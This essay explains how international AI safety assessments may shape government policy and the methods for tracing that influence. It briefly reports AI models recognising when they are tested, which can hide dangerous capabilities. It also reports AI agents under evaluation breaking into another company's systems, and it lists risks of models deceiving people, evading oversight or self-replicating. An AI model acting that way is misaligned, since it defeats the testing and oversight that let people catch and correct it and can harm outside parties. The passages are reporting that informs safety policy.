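# How International Scientific Assessments of AI Influence Policy

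## What are the international AI assessments, and what counts as influence on policy?

An international scientific assessment is a review for decision-makers in which appointed experts judge the state of the evidence on a question. Two cover artificial intelligence (AI): the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit, and the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which began to appear in 2026. Governments asked for both to help them make better decisions about AI, so it is fair to ask which decisions have changed.

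The International AI Safety Report (the Report) began at an AI summit, one of a series of international meetings on AI that a different government hosts each time. The United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea, France and India, and Geneva is next in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to build a shared evidence base on the risks of the most advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page. The Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Twenty-nine countries, the EU,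 the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated people to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The secretariat is split between Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the UK's AI safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks.

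The UN Scientific Panel has a wider remit than the Report. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a body of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and report annually on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. An open call drew over 2,600 applications, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, and the Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026. A month later they elected as co-chairs Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, and Bengio, who also leads the Report. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting at which the Panel presents its report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, including the economy,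 human rights and child safety, and the next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027. Partly to complement the UN's work, the Report's 2026 edition dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered.

| Date | Publication | Meeting close to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Report, interim version | Seoul summit |
| 29 January 2025 | Report, first full edition | Paris summit, February 2025 |
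| 15 October 2025 | Report, first Key Update | none |
| 25 November 2025 | Report, second Key Update | none |
| 3 February 2026 | Report, second full edition | India summit, February 2026 |
| 1 July 2026 | UN Panel, preliminary report | Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July |
| 21 September 2026 | UN Panel, first thematic brief | High-Level Week of the UN General Assembly |

The International AI Safety Report (2025) introduced the two Key Updates, short reports between editions, because the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief deals with a single event, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

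### Influence without recommendations

The Report makes no policy recommendations, and the UN resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Avoiding recommendations probably makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to endorse the same text. It also rules out the easiest way to measure influence, which is to check which recommendations governments later adopted.

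The UN Panel's own origin is an example. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The General Assembly had created both by the end of August 2025, though member states might have done the same without the advice.

The Report makes no recommendations that a government could be recorded as adopting. One of its 2026 findings, for example, is that AI models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A government that believed this might require more testing, require monitoring after release, or fund research into better tests. It might also decide that compulsory testing before release is a waste of money. All of these responses are consistent with the finding, but none of them amounts to adopting it.

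The difference between describing policies and recommending them is admittedly small. One of the Report's three chapters is about managing risk. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that the Report highlights "practical approaches", including model evaluations and "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Officials who want a list of policy options can find one there. But the Report synthesises published research, so the same options also appear elsewhere, and one that ends up in a law may have come from a company's safety policy, a think-tank paper or the original study.

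In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview before the India summit, the Report's chair described the handover in similar terms. He said the Report's findings put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Bengio expected no treaties from the summit but hoped for informal coordination. Such coordination is a real effect if it happens, but it leaves few documents.

### Instrumental, conceptual and strategic use

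Social scientists ran into this difficulty about fifty years ago, when the US government had begun to fund social research on a large scale and people wanted to know whether anyone used it. Carol Weiss, who studied the question for decades, concluded that "use" covers several different things. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) sets out the typology that most later writers start from. Three of its categories matter most here.

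In instrumental use, a finding directly changes a particular decision. This is what most people mean when they say that a report had influence. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) gives a strict version, in which the knowledge leads users to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Suppose a ministry has drafted a rule that requires developers to test a new model once, before release. Its officials then read in an assessment that models can recognise tests, and they add a duty to monitor the model after release. Without the assessment, the ministry would have adopted the draft unchanged.

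Conceptual use changes how policymakers understand or describe a problem, though their decision may stay the same. For example, a parliamentary committee might have always treated AI as a matter of privacy and unfair hiring software. After a briefing on the Report, its members begin to sort the risks as the Report does, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they call a cybersecurity specialist as a witness for the first time. No bill has changed, but the committee will discuss the next one differently.

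In strategic use, someone cites an assessment to support a position they already hold. Weiss called this tactical use, Landry and colleagues call it symbolic, and the William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* calls it political. Suppose a minister promises a national AI testing centre in March, an assessment appears in June, and the minister's budget speech in September presents the centre as a response to the assessment. The citation is genuine, but the assessment did not prompt the promise, which came three months earlier. Scientists often complain about strategic use. The National Research Council is less concerned, reasoning that once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find the evidence harder to ignore.

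Weiss thought that direct use was rare. "Most studies appear to come and go without leaving any discernible mark", she wrote in a 1979 paper that AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. She argued that many conditions must hold at once for research to settle a decision. The decision must be well defined, someone must have the authority to make it, and the issue must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear-cut, arrive while the decision-makers are still considering the issue, and not conflict with strong political interests. Officials more often use research "to orient themselves to problems", as Weiss put it in 1977 in akind of phrase Conaway quotes, and ideas enter policy gradually over years. Weiss did not think this was always good, because wrong or oversimplified ideas enter policy in the same way.

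The exceptions tend to be cases where a rule applies the evidence automatically, as when US law uses a formula to turn census counts into seats in Congress. Outside such cases, the National Research Council found little direct use of evidence, even where a government was trying to use it. In 2011, programmes whose funding depended on clear evidence of effectiveness made up about $1.2 billion of a $670 billion budget for non-military discretionary programmes, or less than 0.2%.

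This pessimism does not fully apply to AI assessments. Weiss and Landry's team were mostly writing about single social science studies, many of which no official had requested, whereas governments commissioned the AI assessments, and these draw on a whole literature. But the assessments do badly on at least one of Weiss's conditions, that findings be clear-cut. The 2026 Report considers it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. Such a wide range may well be justified, but officials can settle very few decisions with it.

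Weiss also counted imposed use as a separate kind, in which a law or a superior obliges officials to apply research, whatever they think of it. The William T. Grant Foundation adds process use, in which people change how they think because they took part in the research, whether or not they read the result. Process use matters for the Report because nominees from some 30 governments and organisations read and criticise its drafts, so some of its effect on those governments could come before publication.

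The categories also overlap in practice. The National Research Council notes that nobody can observe an official's thinking, and that officials themselves probably could not say which kind of use they had made of a document. The minister with the testing centre may have read the assessment, found it convincing and doubled the centre's budget, in which case the same speech would involve both strategic and instrumental use.

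### A ladder of uptake

Since motives are hard to observe, other researchers measure how far a piece of knowledge has progressed towards being used. For a 1998 postal survey of 1,129 Canadian social scientists, Landry and colleagues adapted a scale that Knott and Wildavsky had published in 1980. The scale has six stages, each building on the one before: transmission, cognition (the users read and understood the work), reference, effort, influence and application. Citation, the "reference" stage, comes third, below any attempt to act on the research. One weakness is that the social scientists were reporting on the influence of their own work, which people tend to judge less reliably.

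For AI policy, rungs are more useful if an outsider can check them, mostly by reading official documents. The list below shows how an imaginary country deals with the finding that AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

1. Received: the assessment reaches the people who make policy. Ministry staff attend a briefing on it.
2. Mentioned: an official text or speech names the assessment but rests nothing on it. The minister welcomes its publication.
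3. Cited as evidence: an official text uses a finding to back a specific claim. A consultation paper has a footnote to the assessment where it states that models may behave differently under test.
4. Used in a definition or finding: the government takes over the assessment's concept or conclusion as its own. A bill defines an "adequate evaluation" as one that the model cannot recognise.
5. Used in an operative rule: the material shapes a provision that binds somebody or spends money. The act obliges developers to monitor their models after release, on the ground that earlier tests can mislead.
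6. Followed by changed conduct: developers begin monitoring that they did not do before.

The bottom two rungs are weak evidence of influence for these particular assessments, which reach both easily. Landry and colleagues found that the main barrier for ordinary researchers was the first step, getting results to practitioners at all. The AI assessments clear that barrier by design, since the UN resolution puts the Panel's annual report on the programme of the Global Dialogue, and the Report's editions come out in time for summits. Getting mentioned is nearly as easy. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page names Australia's representative on the advisory panel, summarises the main findings in a few lines and links to the text. The page is meant to tell people that the Report exists and doesn't commit the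 Australian government to anything, so it counts only as a mention, the second rung.

Counting citations can therefore mislead. Suppose that country A publishes an eighty-page AI strategy with forty footnotes to the Report. All forty are in the background chapter, supporting statements such as the Report's figure that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The strategy's twelve measures come word for word from a draft that predates the Report. Country B passes a short act that cites no sources, as is normal for legislation, but drafting notes show that civil servants wrote its monitoring duty after reading the Report's section on testing. Country A has forty citations and country B has none, yet country B stands on the fifth rung of the ladder and country A on the third.

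A high rung does not prove causation either. On the sixth rung, "followed by" means only that one thing came after another. Developers may have started monitoring because of a lawsuit or a security breach. Even on the fifth rung, the drafters of a rule may have worked from the same studies as the Report, rather than from the Report itself. Telling these possibilities apart is the problem of attribution, which has its own methods.

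A lack of evidence on every rung of the ladder also doesn't prove that the Report had no influence. The committee that learned to sort AI risks in a new way might never name the Report in any document, and after a few years its members might not remember where the categories came from. Weiss thought this kind of influence was the most common, but it is also the hardest to detect with the ladder.

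## How can anyone tell whether an assessment changed a policy?

An assessment changed a policy if the policy would have been different without it. Suppose a government adopts a rule on AI testing six months after the Report appears. The Report's effect is the difference between that rule and the one the government would have adopted if the Report had never been written. Nobody can observe this second rule, called the counterfactual, so anyone trying to attribute a policy change to the Report has to either estimate it indirectly or answer an easier question.

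The Report may make only a partial difference. Without it, the government might have adopted a weaker rule, or the same rule two years later. It might also have adopted exactly the same rule because of another document. Suppose officials learn from the Report that models can recognise tests, but would have learned it from their own safety institute a month later. The Report brought the idea into the ministry, but by the counterfactual standard it changed almost nothing. Arguments about influence often go wrong because one side is asking how an idea reached policymakers and the other is asking whether it would have reached them anyway.

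### Four confounders

A policy can resemble an assessment that had no influence on it. Other causes of the resemblance are confounders, and scientific assessments have four main ones.

When a policy matches an assessment, the most common explanation other than influence is probably that both drew on the same source. The Report's 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so anyone drafting a rule in early 2026 had access to the same studies. To tell whether a policy drew on the Report or only on those studies, a researcher can look for something in the policy that appears in the Report but not in its sources, such as the Report's own grouping of risks or a figure calculated for it. A mistake repeated from the Report is even stronger evidence, since two people who read the same study will rarely misread it in the same way.

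Governments can also shape an assessment that they later cite. Member governments approve the policy summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, line by line. They also send in written comments before the approval session, and *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) found that IPCC writers had worked well over 1,000 of them into one 40-page draft. Governments have less power over the AI Report, whose writers can reject any comment but do take feedback from government reviewers and the advisory panel. A ministry that already planned to make companies report AI incidents could ask for a longer passage on incident reporting, get it, and then cite it as independent support.

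It is especially hard to tell how a law would have differed without an assessment when an expert who wrote part of the assessment also advised on the law. The two texts will probably resemble each other because the expert's views went into both. The expert would have held most of those views anyway, but might have learned something from two years of arguing with co-authors, or might have been invited to advise on the law because of the assessment.

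Finally, an outside event can change both the assessment and the policy. After a serious cyberattack, an assessment may add a section on cyberattacks while a parliament passes an act on them, and the act will look like a response to the section. For instance, the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to a UN brief, but governments had heard about the incident from other sources.

These explanations can all be true of the same policy. Process tracing, a method for testing causal claims within one case, originally treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive. A 2019 addendum to David Collier's 2011 article on process tracing adopts a broader scheme by the political scientist Sherry Zaks, in which rivals can also coincide with or include one another. For example, a ministry may start drafting an act because of an attack, take its definition of a dangerous capability from the Report, and copy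 the penalties from an older law. In that case, researchers can establish where the definition came from even though there is no good answer to whether the Report caused the act.

### Counting citations

The easiest method is to count how often policy documents cite the assessment. A researcher searches a database for these citations and sorts the results by date, country and type of document. The usual choice is Overton, a database of policy documents that uses text mining to link them to the research they cite. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022) used Overton to find 10,846 documents about climate change, out of almost 800,000 that had a citation link of any kind.

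The study also shows the limits of such counts. Overton recognised scholarly references only to works with a DOI, the standard identifier for academic publications, and had no documents from mainland China. It also defines policy documents broadly, as anything written mainly for or by policymakers, which includes publications from think tanks and campaign groups. In the climate data, the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that critics accuse of spreading climate misinformation, cited 12,914 papers, more than the World Health Organization and the UK government's website combined. The IPCC cited the most, with 54,251. Overton therefore treats scientific assessments as policy sources, so a paper can receive a "policy citation" before any government has used it.

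National governments may also get their science indirectly. Bornmann and colleagues cite research on COVID-19 policy which found that references to science were concentrated in the documents of intergovernmental organisations, and that national governments mostly used science through those organisations. They propose a chain that runs from scientific assessments to policy briefs and plain-language summaries, then to government reports, and finally to legislation. They base this on citation patterns and did not trace any law back through the chain. If the proposal is roughly right, citations of an assessment should be most common in the documents furthest from binding law, and a law at the end of the chain may cite only the government report before it.

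Overton itself calls policy citations "one narrow measure of evidence use" and notes that policy documents quite often cite a news story or blog post about research. Searching the full text for a name helps a little. The United Nations University tried this with Overton and found mentions of its units that databases relying on identifiers had missed, though it treats a mention as a weaker signal than an entry in a reference list.

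People who code databases by hand can make a different error, which is to record the assessment itself as a policy. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation around the world, lists the Report as "adopted" by the UK's technology department on 29 January 2025 and classifies the event as a "design requirement" for AI development. The department published the Report, but the Report imposes no requirements. Anyone who used these categories to count AI safety rules after January 2025 would count the Report as one of its own effects.

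Citation counts are still useful for finding cases, since they show which governments and topics are worth a closer look and roughly when a document began to circulate. But they can't show whether an assessment changed a policy, because the person who cited it may have already made up their mind.

### Comparing drafts

Laws, codes and strategies usually go through several versions, and where these are public they provide better evidence than the final text alone. A researcher can date each version, find the first one that contains a given passage, and check whether the assessment was available by then. If it was, the researcher then searches older literature for the same wording. A passage that predates every draft of the assessment cannot have come from it, but one that appears a few weeks after publication and shares wording with the assessment that is found nowhere else very probably did.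 The method is weakest for conceptual use, because officials who have absorbed an idea will usually put it in their own words.

Crippa and Bayer used the same technique to study the reverse, how governments had changed an assessment. They collected all 4,954 comments that governments had submitted on the draft summary for policymakers of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. They excluded comments that were purely editorial, came from the EU, made several points or referred to several parts of the text, which left 3,646. Research assistants then compared the draft with the revised text and recorded whether the IPCC's authors had incorporated each comment and whether they had deleted anything because of it. The assistants agreed in 86% of cases on the first question and 94% on the second.

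Authors incorporated 31% of the comments, and 8% led to deletions. Crippa and Bayer also identified who was responsible for each reply by tracing each passage of the summary to its underlying chapters. A country's comments were more likely to succeed when some of the responsible authors worked there. The United States, which had many authors, had 37% of its comments incorporated, and Australia had 43%, but Belgium and St Lucia also did well with few or no authors.

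The 31% figure probably overstates political influence, because the coding counted any change that addressed a comment, and some comments were simply good. For example, the United States asked why solar panels supplied a smaller share of electricity than wind turbines of about the same total capacity, and the authors rewrote a caption to explain it. Any competent reviewer might have got the same result. The finding about shared nationality is harder to dismiss, but Crippa and Bayer also ran an experiment in which they showed IPCC authors comments attributed to randomly assigned countries, and found no favouritism. They argue that the experiment lacked conditions that make favouritism possible in practice, such as shared responsibility for the decision. They may be right, but the null result should still lower confidence in favouritism as the explanation at least somewhat.

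The study was possible only because outsiders could get both the comments and the successive drafts. Anyone measuring reverse influence on the AI Report would need the same kinds of records from its secretariat.

### Process tracing and its four tests

Drafts show when a passage changed but rarely why, so researchers use process tracing to try to find the reason. The researcher lists the competing explanations of a decision, works out what evidence each would have left in files, dates and people's memories, and looks for it. Some evidence is much stronger than other evidence, and the method sorts it into four tests. For example, suppose an imaginary act obliges developers to monitor their models after release, and someone claims that civil servants added this duty because of the Report.

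- A straw-in-the-wind test is weak both ways. The minister praised the Report in a speech that spring. This is slightly more likely if the claim is true, but ministers also praise reports that they haven't opened.
- A hoop test is one that the claim has to pass to survive. The drafters must have had access to the Report's contents before they wrote the duty. If they had not, the claim is false. If they had, little follows, because so did officials in dozens of other countries.
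- A smoking-gun test works the other way round. An internal note reads "add monitoring duty, see Report on test recognition". According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, passing such a test strongly supports an explanation without definitively ruling out the others, and failing it weakens the explanation without eliminating it.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. An example would be a complete drafting file in which ministers approve a bill without the duty, officials read the Report and add it, and nobody has raised the idea before. BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have evidence of this kind.

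Dates make good hoop tests, but they are easy to get wrong with the AI Report because its advisory panel sees drafts. The January 2025 edition could therefore have influenced a clause written in December 2024, and a researcher who relied on the publication date could reject a true claim of influence. When it is unclear who saw which draft and when, comparing dates is only a straw-in-the-wind test.

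Smoking guns are hard to find because most ministries do not publish their drafting notes. Failing to find one is weak evidence that the Report had no influence if nobody outside the ministry could have seen the notes. It is stronger evidence in a country that publishes its files, or after a freedom-of-information request has produced a full set of notes with no trace of the Report.

Evaluators have applied process tracing to real policies. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015) discusses two early attempts, including one to find out whether an index of governments' commitment to fighting hunger had changed policy in Tanzania. In Uganda, a team at the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) studied the national wildlife authority's decision to raise the communities' share of each mountain gorilla permit from $5 to $10. IIED's *Influencing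 policy change in Uganda* reports that a network of conservation groups appeared to have sped up and shaped the decision. An evaluator interviewed in IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* said that the authority had not raised the sum just because the network suggested it, and that process tracing had shown what part the network played.

Knowing what part an assessment played in a policy change does not show how much difference it made. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* says that the method cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) argues that evaluators should accept this, because counterfactual analysis cannot capture the complexity of a policy change, and that it is better to establish whether a clearly defined process took place. This is sensible practical advice, since the process is often all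 that anyone can study. But it overlooks cases where the process is real and the net effect is close to zero, because officials would have learned the same thing a month later without the assessment.

### Putting numbers on the clues

The Uganda team combined process tracing with Bayesian updating, a way of stating how far each piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a claim. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives step-by-step guidelines. The researcher starts with a prior, the probability that the claim is true before looking at a clue. The researcher then estimates how likely the clue would be if the claim were true, and if it were false. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

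The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the prior probability that a report shaped a particular clause in a law is 0.30, which gives odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. The clause turns out to contain a rare phrase that the report also uses. If the chance of this is 0.6 when the report shaped the clause and 0.1 when it did not, the ratio is 6. The new odds are 0.43 × 6 = 2.57, and the new probability is 2.57 ÷ 3.57 = 0.72. The table compares this with two other clues, each taken alone and starting from 0.30.

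| Clue | Chance if the report shaped the clause | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause shares a rare phrase with the report | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.72 |
| Clause shares a common term with the report | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| Law does not cite the report | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The common term is very likely to appear if the report shaped the clause, but it is nearly as likely to appear if it did not, so finding it is almost no evidence of influence. Much of the evidence people offer for influence is weak for the same reason. An AI strategy and the Report may both mention "evaluations" and "safeguards" because almost everyone who writes about AI policy uses those words. The missing citation lowers the probability, but only to about 0.18, because laws often leave out the sources their drafters used.

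The four tests fit the same scheme. In a hoop test, researchers look for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the claim were true, so its absence badly weakens the claim. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would hardly ever exist if the claim were false.

Two of the inputs are open to doubt, the prior and the chance of seeing the clue if the claim is false. A sceptic who starts with a prior of 0.10 and finds the rare phrase only gets to 0.40. The figure of 0.1 for the second input assumes that the drafters would have had to come up with the phrase more or less by themselves. If an afternoon's search of the older literature shows that the phrase comes from a well-known paper that both the drafters and the report's writers had read, that chance might rise to 0.5. The ratio would then fall from 6 to 1.2 and the probability from 0.72 to 0.34, leaving the rare phrase as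 uninformative as a common term.

The ratios for several clues can be multiplied together only if the clues are independent of one another, both when the claim is true and when it is false. If the three clues in the table meet this condition, multiplying their ratios gives a probability of 0.62. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) shows that Bayes' rule is a rearrangement of the product rule of probability, under which the chance of two things together is the chance of the first times the chance of the second *given the first*. So the second clue needs a ratio that takes the first one into account.

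Suppose the rare phrase also appears in the law's explanatory notes. The probability should stay at 0.72, because whoever wrote the notes had the clause in front of them and would have copied the phrase wherever it came from. Given the first clue, the second was nearly certain either way, so its ratio is about 1. Treating it as a new clue with a ratio of 6 would wrongly raise the probability to 0.94.

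Dependence between clues can also make one of them stronger. Multiplying the ratios for the rare phrase and the missing citation, as if they were independent, gives a probability of 0.58. But drafters who copy a report's exact wording may be more likely than others to cite it. If so, the chance that drafters who took the phrase from the report would not cite it might be 0.3 instead of 0.5. The ratio for the missing citation then drops to 0.32, and the probability given both clues falls to 0.45.

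The estimates are still judgements, and giving them to two decimal places can make them look better founded than they are. But because they are numbers, a critic can say which one is wrong and see whether correcting it would change the answer.

### Contribution analysis

The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can test with an experiment. In *Contribution analysis* (2008), he says the method provides reasonable evidence about a programme's contribution if evaluators verify the programme's theory of change (an account of how each step is supposed to lead to the next) and consider other factors that could have produced the outcome.

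In contribution analysis, an evaluator first writes down the steps by which a programme could affect a decision, along with the ways that sequence could fail. For an AI assessment, the steps might be that officials receive the text, understand a finding, think it matters for a decision they are about to make, and change their draft, and that the change survives negotiation. The evaluator gathers evidence on each step, puts together the resulting story, identifies where critics would attack it, and collects more evidence at those points. The method differs from process tracing mainly in that the evaluator starts with a programme and looks for what it helped to produce, rather than starting with a decision and looking for what produced it.

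That makes contribution analysis useful for finding the step at which influence stopped. If officials understood a finding but had already sent their bill to parliament, a better-written summary would not have helped. The weakness is that the evaluator starts from the programme's own account of how it works, and is often employed by the organisation that runs the programme. Several causes can each have contributed, and the method cannot measure how much each one did.

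### Asking the people involved

Some of the evidence exists only in people's memories, so most evaluations include interviews or surveys. An interview with the official who drafted a clause can reveal what that person was reading, which alternatives the ministry had rejected, and whether the sources in the footnotes were found before or after the clause was written. Interviews work best when the interviewer asks for details that can be checked, such as who circulated a summary and before which meeting. If asked "Did the Report influence you?", people mostly give a polite answer. Bornmann and colleagues also quote Vilkins and Grant, who warn in a study of Australian government departments that the evidence officials cite differs from the evidence they report using.

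Participants in an assessment can describe effects that leave no documents behind. *Global environmental assessments* (Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch, 2017) drew on participants' accounts of an IPCC report and of the UN's fifth *Global Environment Outlook*. It found that assessments create or alter relationships between people, which affect how ideas spread. Researchers could not detect this effect by counting citations. But people who have spent years on an assessment are not neutral judges of whether it was worthwhile.

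A survey of users has a similar problem. Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an *Emissions Gap Report*, which compares countries' climate pledges with the cuts needed to stay within agreed temperature limits. UNEP has surveyed delegates at the annual climate conferences on whether they use the report. *Impact of scientific research on the international climate regime* (Alcamo, Olhoff and Höhne, 2025) reports that the share of national delegates who said they had used it to prepare their country's pledge rose from 26% in 2016 to 72% in 2021, and was 63% in 2023.

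This evidence of instrumental use is weaker than it looks, because the survey had only 12 respondents in 2023 and has never had more than 82. Delegates who have read a report are also more likely to answer questions about it. UNEP ran the survey on its own report, and Olhoff works at UNEP's climate centre in Copenhagen. A larger problem, which Alcamo and colleagues acknowledge, is that without a counterfactual analysis they cannot tell whether the reports have narrowed the emissions gap, which remains wide.

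Researchers can test whether politicians know what is in an assessment, rather than asking whether they use it. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* (Kenny and Geese, 2025) reports such a test of 100 British members of parliament in autumn 2023. The MPs had to choose, from six dates between 2025 and 2050, the one by which the IPCC said global emissions had to peak to keep warming within 1.5°C. The answer, 2025, had been in headlines across the British press the year before. Just under 15% of the MPs got it right, about the same as the public and slightly below the roughly 17% expected from random guessing.

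Results this poor make it unlikely that this finding had changed how most MPs thought about the timing of climate policy. But Kenny and Geese tested only one finding, and they note that politicians may have other knowledge that would lead them to act. The result also doesn't cover ministers' advisers and civil servants. They write most of the legislation, so an assessment can shape a law through them even if most of the MPs who vote on the law could not explain it.

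### Comparing cases with and without the assessment

The most direct way to estimate what would have happened without an assessment is to look at a similar case that it did not reach. If two countries had the same AI policies in 2024 and only one received the Report, any later difference between their policies would be some evidence of the Report's influence. But the Report is free online, so there is no group of countries without access to it. Researchers could compare countries that nominated someone to the advisory panel with those that did not, but the nominating countries were probably more interested in AI safety to begin with.

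Comparing topics may work better than comparing countries. If the Report directs governments' attention, their attention to topics the 2026 edition dropped, such as bias and copyright, should have weakened after February 2026 relative to the topics it kept. Even this comparison could mislead, because the UN's work on the dropped topics might make up for any loss of attention.

A researcher should look at failures as well as successes. IPBES, the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, published an assessment of pollinators in 2016. IPBES's *Pollination Assessment* page describes an "ever-expanding list" of national pollinator strategies "premised on" the assessment's results, and names France, the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea among the countries that have them. This may well be right, but a list of countries that acted is not enough to establish it. A researcher would also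 need to count the countries that received the same assessment and did nothing, and those that had begun work on a strategy before 2016.

### Has anyone evaluated the AI assessments?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic evaluation of the influence of either the International AI Safety Report or the UN Scientific Panel. An evaluation could draw on existing official announcements and records of who cited what. The Report's secretariat may keep its own notes on who uses the text, as many assessment bodies do.

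Older assessment bodies have found it difficult to tell whether their work changed policy, even with a budget for finding out. IPBES keeps a database of its impacts, called TRACK, and commissions outside reviews. The latest, *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025), drew on 195 survey responses and on interviews and focus groups with more than 110 people. It concluded that IPBES is very successful at producing credible science but should do more to make its assessments relevant and specific enough for governments to use. More than a decade after governments founded IPBES, the review also called a better understanding of policy uptake "crucial" to the organisation's future.

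Many of the people they consulted were also authors, committee members or staff of IPBES. Such people know much more about how an assessment is made than about what happens inside a ministry afterwards. An evaluation of the AI Report that relied on its writers and advisory panel would have the same weakness. A more useful evaluation would pick a handful of rules, including some that did not draw on the Report, and trace each one back through its drafts and the people who wrote them. It is too early to do this for the UN Panel, because its preliminary report came out only five months ago and many governments take longer than that to draft a bill.

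## What did the AI summits and the UN dialogue do with the assessments?

The AI summits are the obvious first place to look for any influence the Report has on governments. The Report grew out of the Bletchley summit, its editions come out shortly before later summits, and the texts that governments sign there are short and public. The table compares one text from each summit. For Seoul, this is the statement that ministers agreed to on the second day.

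| Text | Names the Report? | Verb | Commitment that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | No, it did not exist yet | none | Build a shared evidence base, which became the Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes, the interim version | "note" | Work together on "future evidence-based reports on AI risk" |
| Paris, February 2025 | No, but names the planned UN Panel | "reaffirmed" | Set up the Panel and the Global Dialogue |
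| New Delhi, February 2026 | No, nor the UN Panel | none | none |

### Seoul: a mention and a promise

Governments at Bletchley had no assessment to use, but their declaration gives a baseline for what they were already willing to put in writing. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article about the later Paris statement, quotes its warning of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control".

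Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They wrote that they "note the publication" of the interim Report. Diplomats use "note" for documents that they neither endorse nor reject. By contrast, the ministers "commend" South Korea and the UK for co-chairing the summit and "affirm the unique role" of AI safety institutes. They promised to support more reports like the interim Report and looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit, but they did not commit to act on its findings. Their response counts as a mention, the second rung on the ladder of uptake.

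The Report is more likely to have influenced the rest of the statement, because the risks it covers are also in the Report. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe without precautions.

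The timing makes it hard to credit the Report with this wording. The interim version came out only days before the ministers met, and 28 parties rarely negotiate a text that fast. But some ministries may have already known the Report's contents from the drafts that its advisory panel saw.

A bigger problem for the claim is that governments had used the same ideas before the Report existed. The Bletchley declaration covered both misuse and loss of control. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of rich democracies produced in 2023. The code covered testing for biological threats and for the risk of models "self-replicating". Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the code drew heavily on promises leading AI companies had made to that administration. So this list of risks had already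 passed from the companies to Washington and on to the G7, and could have reached Seoul without the Report.

The ministers asked for "further empirical data" on the risks from highly autonomous models but not on those from weapons, which is slightly better evidence that the Report influenced them. An assessment that weighed the evidence on both risks could have prompted this distinction, but so could a delegation that doubted the risk from autonomous models and wanted a hedge in the text. Only the successive drafts could show which explanation is right. Apart from this possible influence, the Report probably changed little in the ministers' account of the risks.

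### What happened to the thresholds

The ministers aimed to have proposals on thresholds ready for governments to consider before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and, as Transformer pointed out, no way of developing them later. AI companies had promised at Seoul to write safety frameworks, but the Paris signatories only "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The New Delhi declaration does not mention thresholds.

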